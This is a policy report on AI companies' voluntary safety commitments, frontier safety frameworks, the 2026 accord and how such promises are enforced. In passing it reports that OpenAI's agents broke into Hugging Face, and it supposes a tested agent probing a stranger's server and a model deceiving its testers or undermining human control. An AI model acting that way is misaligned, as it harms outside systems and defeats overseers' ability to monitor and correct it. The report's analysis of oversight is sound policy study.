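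President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" when he announced them (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Some of the commitments are concrete. A company either has a programme to detect insider threats or it doesn't, and anyone can look for the model reports. But the first commitment doesn't say how much red-teaming is enough, and the last two would be hard for any large company to break.

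None of the eight commitments clearly obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing. The preamble says companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before introducing them, but the commitments themselves cover testing and reporting. Critics could say that a developer who released a model that tested badly had failed to "proactively manage the risks of AI", in the words of the seventh commitment, but nobody has defined what that involves.

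### Which models the commitments covered

Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4 and four other models as examples of that frontier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) therefore concluded that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models. The model-specific commitments did not cover GPT-4, the model behind Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

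The commitments cover models that are "overall more powerful" than current ones, but "current" is ambiguous. If it means as of July 2023, the commitments cover any later model more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and most large developers now have one. If it means the day of each release, they cover only a model more powerful than everything else on the market. The list of named models suggests the first reading, which is also more useful. However, the text includes no test for "overall more powerful", so a company could dispute whether its model is covered under either reading.

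The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead uses each signer's own best model as the comparison. It also added qualifications. Red teams now had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That seems sensible, since there is little point in testing whether Adobe's image generator can copy itself onto another computer. The companies would also share information in ways consistent with their "contractual obligations", which could matter more because a company might cite a confidentiality clause in a partnership to justify withholding a warning.

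### What Microsoft added

Microsoft (2023) published 14 commitments of its own in a document dated 19 July, two days before Biden's announcement. Several go beyond the White House text:

- Independent experts from outside Microsoft would red-team any new, highly capable model that Microsoft trained itself, before release. The tests would cover dangerous capabilities.
- Microsoft would write a safety plan before it began training such a model.
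- If it used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, it would install "safety brakes" that could disengage or deactivate the system.
- It would follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, and say so in its contracts with customers.
- It would publish a transparency report every year.

The contract term is unusual because it turns a pledge to the government into a statement that paying customers can rely on. The transparency report is the easiest promise to check, and Microsoft published one in 2024.

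Other commitments were promises to support policies. Microsoft said it would support licensing for developers of highly capable models, who would have to notify a new regulator before large training runs. Data-centre operators would also need licences, including Microsoft's own Azure, so this was a substantial proposal for a cloud company to make. But the commitment is almost impossible to break, because Microsoft could keep it by publishing a policy paper, and the document already cites one.

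The strictest promises covered models that Microsoft had not yet built. For the OpenAI models it sold through Azure, Microsoft promised to refer customers to any red-teaming results OpenAI made available and to use OpenAI's documentation. It also promised that people outside the product team would test its own high-risk products, although these testers could work for Microsoft. Relying on OpenAI's tests avoids duplication, but it gives customers no independent assessment of the model itself.

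### How researchers scored the companies

In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence of what all 16 signers of the commitments had done. They chose a flagship model or system for each company as of 31 December 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored it on 30 yes-or-no indicators, making 480 judgments in all.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and gave a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the wording left a lot of room for interpretation, although the study calls the agreement substantial. The researchers attribute the disagreements to ambiguous commitments and uneven company documents.

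The indicator for external red-teaming shows how they got from a promise to a score:

1. The commitment says companies will develop a detailed red-teaming regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts", for all major public releases within scope.
2. The researchers required a structured exercise devoted to outside testing, along with a description of what the outsiders did. A bug bounty didn't count.
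3. For Microsoft, they found a report that it was building capacity for external red-teaming. The report did not make clear whether outside experts had tested Microsoft's models.
4. Microsoft scored zero on the indicator. One more point would have raised its total from 73.3% to 76.7%, level with Google.

This is awkward for Microsoft, because outside red-teaming was one of the promises it had made more firmly than the White House asked. But the score doesn't prove that Microsoft broke a promise. Microsoft could argue that neither promise applied to Phi-4, a relatively small model, because it was neither "highly capable" nor more powerful than GPT-4. The company could also have hired outside testers without publicising it.

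The researchers were more generous to Nvidia and Stability AI, giving each the same point for taking part in the 2023 Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The study scored both companies on models released in 2024, which the event could not have tested.

### The results

The average score was 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta both scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to publish anything.

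The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The first seven signers also scored higher than the eight that joined in September 2023, by 69.0% to 44.6%.

| Commitment | Average score | Microsoft's score | Indicator that fewest companies met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | 33% | Testing for all the listed risks (2 of 16) |
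| 2. Information sharing | 53% | 75% | Sharing non-public information with governments (2 of 16) |
| 3. Security of model weights | 23% | 67% | Detecting insider threats (2 of 16, one of them by default) |
| 4. Reports from outsiders | 34% | 100% | Offering new bounties, contests or prizes (4 of 16) |
| 5. Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | Marking audio (14 of 16) |
| 6. Public reporting | 64% | 71% | Publishing safety evaluations, and publishing results of adversarial tests (5 of 16 each) |
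| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | Empowering trust and safety teams (2 of 16) |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | Helping citizens understand AI (0 of 16) |

The sixth commitment shows most clearly what companies like to publish. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five published safety evaluations that met the study's criteria.

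On information sharing, every company earned a point for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models.

Some of the zeros were harsh. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, even though Microsoft had hosted a series on AI with the comedian Trevor Noah and launched a $2 million AI literacy fund with OpenAI. The researchers rejected the series because it was a one-off, and the fund because it covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. Reasonable people could have scored either one differently, which is as much a problem with the commitment as with the scoring.

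### Why the scores need careful reading

The study gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference seems to come entirely from how Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments and companies, was scored. According to the study's appendix, Palantir received all three points by default because, as far as the researchers know, it isn't a frontier model developer. Giving it zero instead lowers the average to 16.7%, which rounds to the abstract's figure, and raises the number of companies scoring zero from ten to 11, which also matches the abstract. The 22.9% figure is consistent with the study's 53.3% overall average, which includes Palantir's default points, but the 17% figure better describes how well model developers had shown that they protected their weights.

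Default points matter even more for the fifth commitment, where companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for marking AI-generated content. Palantir earned seven of its 14 points by default across the two commitments, and Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, earned four of its 11 this way. The 92% average is therefore a poor measure of how widely companies label their output, though most of those that did make images or audio scored well.

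Other choices lowered scores. The fourth commitment lets a company either set up new bounties or add AI to an existing programme. The study scores these as two separate points, so Google and Amazon, which had added AI to existing programmes, got only 50% on a promise they had arguably kept in full. If either option had earned full marks, the average would have been 50% instead of 34%.

The later signers can also complain that the point for red-teaming coverage required testing for every risk listed in the first commitment. That requirement follows the July text, but companies that signed in September had promised to consider those risks only where relevant. Adobe lost a point partly because it didn't show that it had tested for dangers its image generator couldn't plausibly pose.

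The biggest limitation is that the researchers could score only what companies published. A company with an excellent but secret programme for detecting spies among its staff would have scored zero for it. The researchers acknowledge that there are good reasons not to describe such defences in detail, but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so others could presumably disclose something without making theft easier. Meta scored zero on insider threats because it had described a programme it intended to carry out but had not shown that it had done so.

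The opposite error is also possible, because a company can describe a sound procedure and not follow it, as Microsoft's joint review with OpenAI shows. OpenAI earned a point for a system that controls which employees can access its model weights, but the researchers could not check how well the system worked.

A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did. Microsoft helped found the coalition behind the C2PA labelling standard in 2021, two years before it promised the White House that it would label images. Measuring the effect of signing would require comparing companies before and after July 2023, or comparing signers with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers did better because their business practices already suited the commitments, which seems likely to me.

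Company statements are an even weaker guide. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published details of its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty that didn't clearly cover its AI systems. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers about their progress, and six replied. It found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing or public reporting, which roughly matches the later study's findings.

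The leading companies could show that they had kept most of their promises, but many of the others could not. I would put more weight on the gaps between companies than on the exact percentages, because most of the scoring problems affect only a few points each, while more than 30 points separate the Forum's members from the rest.

### What has changed since 2024

Some companies would score differently now. In March 2025, Forum members signed their agreement to warn each other about dangerous flaws, and by May 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let the nonprofit METR study non-public information about their AI agents. Both would strengthen the evidence that companies kept the second commitment, at least the part about sharing information with each other and with outside experts.

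Microsoft's 2023 promises have also become easier to check, because the company has now trained its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, which fits the description of a "highly capable" model much better than Phi-4 did. A reader could ask which outside experts red-teamed the model before release, and whether Microsoft wrote a safety plan before training began.

The events of 2026 also show how little the 2023 commitments covered. OpenAI scored highest in the study, but in July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face. This didn't necessarily violate any of the eight commitments. They ask companies to test whether a model can help with hacking and to publish the results, but they don't require a company to stop its own model from attacking someone.

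### The four layers of the 2026 accord

The 2023 commitments were supposed to lead to regulation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action", and Biden later issued an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

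On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It is a joint commitment by companies, so it can't require the government to do anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of controls. To see how they should fit together, suppose that an agent under test begins probing a stranger's server:

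1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It looks especially at cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and is supposed to make sure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. In this case the monitoring should notice the probing and cut the agent's connection.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes any problems. It might stage a fake intrusion to see whether the alarm goes off.
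3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An outside body makes the same kind of assessment. It might stage intrusions that the company's staff don't know about.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The accord is better designed than the 2023 commitments to address the failures that companies had in the summer of 2026. A red team can discover that a model is good at hacking, but not whether the company would notice the model doing it. The accord asks for people to check that, and it requires their findings to reach directors who can overrule the engineers.

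Its main weakness is that the auditor assesses whether controls work as intended, and the company decides what it intends. If a developer designed its monitoring to review one in every thousand agent sessions, an auditor could confirm that the monitoring worked as intended while the other 999 went unreviewed. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass under very different standards. The words "auditor or evaluator" also leave open whether the outsider has to test the models or could just inspect the company's records.

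The accord seems to omit several topics from the 2023 commitments. In the accounts by Business Standard, Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, its layers don't include labels on AI-generated images, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, or research on bias. They also don't include a public report, and the auditor reports to the board committee, so the public might learn only that an audit took place.

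| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Specific about protecting weights and the contents of model reports; vague about how much testing is enough and about societal risks | Specific about who checks the controls; leaves the strength of the controls to each company |
| Deadline | None. Companies intend to keep them until regulation covers the same issues | None in the September text. Dates followed on 3 December |
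| Verification | None, apart from the companies' own public reports. Wang and colleagues did their scoring independently | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee; no common method |
| Penalty | None | None stated |

The two texts also treat future laws differently. In 2023, the companies planned to keep their commitments until regulations replaced them. Yeni Safak reports that the 2026 signers committed to the four layers whether or not they become mandatory. It says each firm "must" establish the layers, while Business Standard and Hindustan Times say companies are "expected" to. This difference in wording would matter if a company skipped a layer and then denied promising it.

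### What the signers have done since September

The main public step so far is the 3 December meeting, where the White House and the signers set the deadlines of 31 December and 31 January. Together, the two dates cover all four layers, whereas the 2023 commitments had no deadlines.

The companies may hire their auditors before anyone has agreed on what an auditor should test. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a starting point for standards across the industry. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a separate standards body to certify auditors, and it isn't expected to launch before early 2027. A first audit to an improvised standard is still worth having, as long as the company doesn't keep using that lenient standard once a better one exists.

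Government checks are less certain. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name any members or explain how it would work. On the day of the accord, he also signed a separate order that gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence." That proposal wouldn't establish which of a company's models need an audit.

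The 2023 experience suggests what to ask once the deadlines pass. A researcher could write indicators for the accord much more easily than Wang and colleagues could for the earlier text:

- Has the company named its auditor or evaluator?
- Did the outsider test unreleased models, or only read documents?
- Who wrote the standard that the outsider used?
- Has the board committee met, and does it include anyone who works for the company?
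- Has the company published the findings, or at least what it changed because of them?

A company could do everything the December statement requires and still leave most of these questions unanswered. Anthropic already has a webpage that lists its voluntary commitments and the steps it has taken on each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other developers copy it. Outsiders can use the page to check the company's claims one at a time, though the page itself doesn't show that Anthropic has kept its promises. All six signers could publish something similar for the accord in January.

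## What do companies' own safety frameworks bind them to?

Safety frameworks mainly bind companies to test their most capable models and to act on the results. Each company decides which results count as dangerous and can change its rules later. In several frameworks, the company also promises to stop work on a model it can't make safe enough. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind and dropped it in February 2026.

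### What companies agreed to in Seoul

Most of these frameworks follow from a pledge to governments. On 21 May 2024, the UK government and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among them. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company would:

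- set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and give examples;
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
- describe what it will do if a model reaches one.

In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. This promise was firmer than anything in the 2023 White House commitments.

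But each company sets its own thresholds. A developer could declare a model intolerable only if it can create a pandemic virus without human help. The developer could then release a model that coaches a biology student through the same work without breaking its promise. Under the Seoul text, companies should take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The text doesn't specify who should check.

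MLex (2025) reported that four more companies (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) had signed by 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit. In the latest count, from December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, six had published nothing (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

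Some of the 12 frameworks also lack the halting conditions that the Seoul text asked for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. Microsoft's framework had both and Cohere's had neither.

### Following a model through Microsoft's framework

Microsoft published its framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later. The current version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), tracks five capabilities:

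- helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- helping someone carry out highly destructive cyberattacks;
- completing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research;
- undermining human control, so that people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down;
- manipulating people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

Suppose Microsoft trains a large model for scientific research, and it turns out to be unusually good at biology. Microsoft first has to screen it, because the company screens every model covered by the frontier AI rules in laws such as those of the EU, California and New York. This scope is sensible because Microsoft can't narrow those laws by itself.

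The screening uses benchmarks (standard tests) of six general skills, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft runs them at several stages of training, again before deployment, and at least every six months. A model that shows "frontier capabilities" then gets a deeper assessment. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) defined this phrase as performing significantly better than the best existing models in one skill, or better than them in most of the skills. The current version doesn't define it, so Microsoft can decide how high a model must score to trigger this assessment.

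In the deeper assessment, testers try to draw out everything the biology model can do, because a dangerous model could otherwise look harmless. They might train it further on the dangerous task or connect it to other software, using the resources a real attacker would have. Microsoft also engages outside experts "in ways that are appropriate to the risk profile of the model". That can mean giving them access to the model, or only asking them to review Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outsiders.

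The model then gets a rating for each capability. The framework doesn't say which team or executive assigns it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the ratings work like this:

| Rating | What the model can do | What Microsoft has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gives only information that is already public, or doesn't answer | Follow its ordinary rules for AI products |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known threat | Follow its ordinary rules for AI products |
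| High | Gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert working on a new threat, or to someone with a general science education working on a known one | Review the model further, reduce the risk to medium or low before release, and secure it against most cybercriminals and insiders |
| Critical | Gives an expert "meaningful uplift" with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | The same, with the highest level of security, which Microsoft has yet to specify fully |

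Microsoft's framework gives no number for "meaningful uplift", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. If science graduates completed 30% more of the steps towards a known weapon when they used the model, reviewers could disagree about whether that was meaningful.

Microsoft can also consider how much the model adds to tools that people already have, including open-weight models. If another company had already released an equally capable open-weight model, Microsoft could give its own a lower rating. This has some logic, since withholding the second model would protect fewer people. But it also means Microsoft's standard can fall when its competitors are careless.

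The framework has no thresholds for loss of control or manipulation. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for these risks and how much risk to accept. If the biology model learned to deceive its testers, Microsoft would have no published rule for rating that.

If the model is rated high for biology, Microsoft could train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it, or release it only to trusted users at first. It would then retest the model, and the rating would have to fall to medium or low. If it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, Microsoft says "we will pause development and deployment" until better safeguards exist. It repeated this promise in a report published through the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

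This is the firmest sentence in the framework, because it uses the word "will" and covers development as well as release. Its weakness is that Microsoft judges whether it has reduced the risk "sufficiently". The framework also doesn't name anyone with the duty to order a pause.

The executive officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, "or their delegates", make the final decision on release. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must include an argument that the risk is medium or low, that the benefits outweigh it, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The executives must also judge whether their staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. The framework doesn't specify how senior a delegate must be, and nobody outside Microsoft has to agree. Internal auditors and the company's board have oversight, but the framework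 gives neither an explicit veto over a release.

### Models from OpenAI

Microsoft's framework never mentions OpenAI. It clearly covers another company's model only if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes it, meaning that Microsoft trains the finished model further, using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing that was, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations.

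This trigger requires a lot of fine-tuning. If OpenAI used 3 × 10^25 calculations to train a model and Microsoft used another 10^24 to adapt it for an office assistant, Microsoft would have added only a thirtieth of the original computation. The trigger wouldn't apply, even though much smaller amounts of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

Microsoft's other trigger, for any model within the scope of frontier AI laws, seems more likely to cover only Microsoft's own models. A literal reading could include OpenAI's models too, but those laws mostly place duties on the developer, and Microsoft describes the framework elsewhere in the document as governing "first party frontier model development at Microsoft".

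An unmodified OpenAI model would still go through Microsoft's broader AI governance programme, which covers everything the company deploys. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Those totals don't show how many releases the reviewers changed or stopped. Microsoft's promise to pause is in its frontier framework, so it probably doesn't apply to a model that Microsoft only resells. For the most serious risks, customers would depend mostly on OpenAI's framework and on whatever remains of the two companies' Deployment Safety Board.

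### How the frameworks scored

Microsoft's framework is about average for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, graded the 12 published frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the 12.

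| Part of the framework | Microsoft | Median | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 13% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 28% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 54% |

The 54% makes it harder for companies to argue that stronger promises are impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each of them. This is especially true of governance, where the gap between the median and the best passages is widest. A company can put someone in charge of risk without first solving an unsolved scientific problem, such as how to measure precisely whether a model could help build a weapon.

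Few companies clearly have an executive risk officer. The median score on this measure was 0%. Microsoft got 25% because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail, while Anthropic got 75%. Such an officer matters because the other executives who decide on a release may also be responsible for the product's sales.

The study's criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. One criterion asks a company to state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and severity. No framework scored above 10% on it. An aircraft manufacturer can estimate the chance of an engine failure from millions of flights, but an AI developer has no comparable record of attempts to build weapons with its models. A score of 18% therefore partly reflects how demanding the standard is, and the researchers describe their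 benchmark as aspirational.

They also graded documents rather than conduct, so a company could score well by writing an impressive framework and ignoring it, or score badly despite excellent safety practices because its framework was vague. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The study also gives credit for having a threshold without checking whether it is low enough, so a company could earn credit for a promise that may do little even if kept.

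This helps explain why Microsoft scored 73% in the study of the White House commitments and only 18% here. Both scores can be fair because Microsoft can show that it does many of the things it promised the White House, while its framework contains few firm rules that outsiders could use to predict what it would do with a dangerous model.

Individual scores are open to argument. On pausing development when safeguards fall short, xAI got 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", while Microsoft promised to pause without hedging and got 25% or less. Microsoft's score seems harsh, even allowing for its vague trigger for pausing. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%.

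The researchers finished their assessment before February 2026, so they must have graded the first version of Microsoft's framework. The current version would probably score higher on identifying risks, Microsoft's weakest area, because it describes how the company looks for new dangers and works out who might misuse a model and how.

### How companies change their frameworks

A company can normally change its framework without anyone else's permission. The Seoul text allows this as long as companies publish their reasons. Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before adoption, and the company promises to publish important ones within 30 days.

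Microsoft's 2026 revision strengthened its framework in some places and weakened it in others. It added loss of control and manipulation to the tracked capabilities, but without thresholds. Microsoft had promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, but now repeats it only when something material changes the risk of a model in use. It also now reviews the framework once a year instead of every six months.

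In the framework's change log, Microsoft describes both changes as "adjusting" the timing, so readers have to compare the two versions to learn that it now promises to do each activity less often. This may be reasonable, since the screening tests still take place every six months and could reveal a problem, and repeating a long assessment of an unchanged model might find nothing new. Microsoft's only stated reason is that the changes follow regulation and "emerging industry standards".

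xAI made a more worrying change. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. A draft doesn't bind a company, but the case shows how easily a company can remove a limit that one of its models has already passed.

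Some laws now penalise companies for breaching their own frameworks, which gives companies a further reason to keep the wording loose.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under its if-then rules, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if, for example, a model became capable enough to help with a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

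Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it first put its stricter security standard into effect, it excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that the standard had to stop. Stelling and colleagues point out that the version then in force also let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer built equally dangerous models without them.

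Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

- **Its thresholds were unclear in practice.** Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that newer models are available before they end.
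- **Governments had done little.** Anthropic had hoped that they would respond as models became more dangerous, but politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
- **One company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards.** The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

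Competition was also a factor. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and will grade its own progress towards them. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts will review it in some circumstances.

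The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI company are worthless, and asked why another developer should make one if Anthropic couldn't keep its own.

Anthropic seems to have withdrawn the pledge rather than broken it. The policy had always allowed revisions, and Anthropic says it made this one before reaching the higher levels. But the critics have the stronger argument about what the pledge was worth. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became more dangerous and it couldn't build adequate safeguards. It now thinks this may happen, which suggests that the pledge would soon have mattered.

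The best defence of the change is that a pause by Anthropic alone might have achieved little. If OpenAI and Google carried on, the public would face similar dangers, and a relatively cautious company would have less influence over the technology. That could well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise in the hope that other companies and governments would follow its example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and several governments later required developers to publish one, but this wasn't enough for Anthropic to keep the pledge.

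Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made it clearer that the company is "free to" pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. Version 3.2, later that month, made a more useful change by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the outside reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. METR's *Published company policies* already lists a version 3.4.

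## Who can enforce a safety commitment?

Only a few parties can enforce a safety commitment, and which ones depends mostly on who received it. Microsoft and OpenAI can sue each other over their contract. Regulators and investors can act against misleading statements, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold OpenAI to the conditions of its 2025 restructuring. Newer laws let governments fine some developers that break their own safety frameworks. No court appears to have made a company keep a promise about the risks of frontier models, but several cases that began in 2026 could lead to a ruling close to that.

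### The other party to the contract

Suppose the partnership agreement still requires "appropriate safety guardrails" and Microsoft offers a post-AGI model without any. OpenAI could sue, but it would have to prove that the term was binding, that Microsoft had breached it and, to recover more than a token sum, that the breach had cost OpenAI money. If the model helped a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, most of the loss would fall on the hospital and its patients, and a court would not normally compensate OpenAI for those losses.

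OpenAI could also ask for a court order requiring Microsoft to withdraw the model, which would do more for safety than damages would. But the judge would first have to decide what "appropriate" meant.

The hospital would probably have no claim under the contract, unless the companies had meant to let outsiders enforce it. It might still sue for negligence, but that claim wouldn't depend on the promise.

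Either company can also waive a term that protects it. Neither appears to have sued the other over safety, even after Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. If the agreement sends disputes to private arbitration, as many commercial contracts do, the public might never hear about a safety dispute.

The contracts mentioned obligations to outsiders, but only to protect Microsoft. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI assured Microsoft in 2019, 2021 and 2023 that their agreements would not put OpenAI in breach of any obligation to a third party. If OpenAI had made its donors a promise that conflicted with the agreements, Microsoft could have complained that the assurance was false, but the donors could not have relied on it.

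### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone. Customers can't sue under the same law.

For years the FTC has treated a company's failure to follow its own privacy policy as deception. A safety framework is similar in some ways. The company publishes it voluntarily and tells customers about internal practices they can't check.

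The same reasoning could apply to the 2026 White House accord, even though President Trump called it only "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A signer might, for example, tell hospitals in its sales material that an outside auditor has examined its controls, when the auditor has only held a video call with its staff. A reasonable buyer would think the auditor had tested something. The claim would also be material, because a hospital choosing between two suppliers might well pick the audited one.

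A case based on the signature alone would be much weaker. On 29 September the signers mostly described their plans, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed a one-page document. The FTC would probably have to show that a company never meant to carry out the accord, or that customers took it to describe existing controls. The follow-up statements due by 31 December and 31 January are a better basis for a case because they should contain factual claims that can turn out to be false.

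The usual remedy is an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires the company to stop making the claim and keep records, and may require it to admit outside assessors. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can if the company then violates the order. This process is slow, but it can make a voluntary promise binding. Facebook settled a case over its privacy promises in 2012 without a fine, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the resulting order.

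The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The New York Post, which broke the story, said the inquiry had been under way for months (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, subpoenas used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The FTC asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and it plans to make top executives testify.

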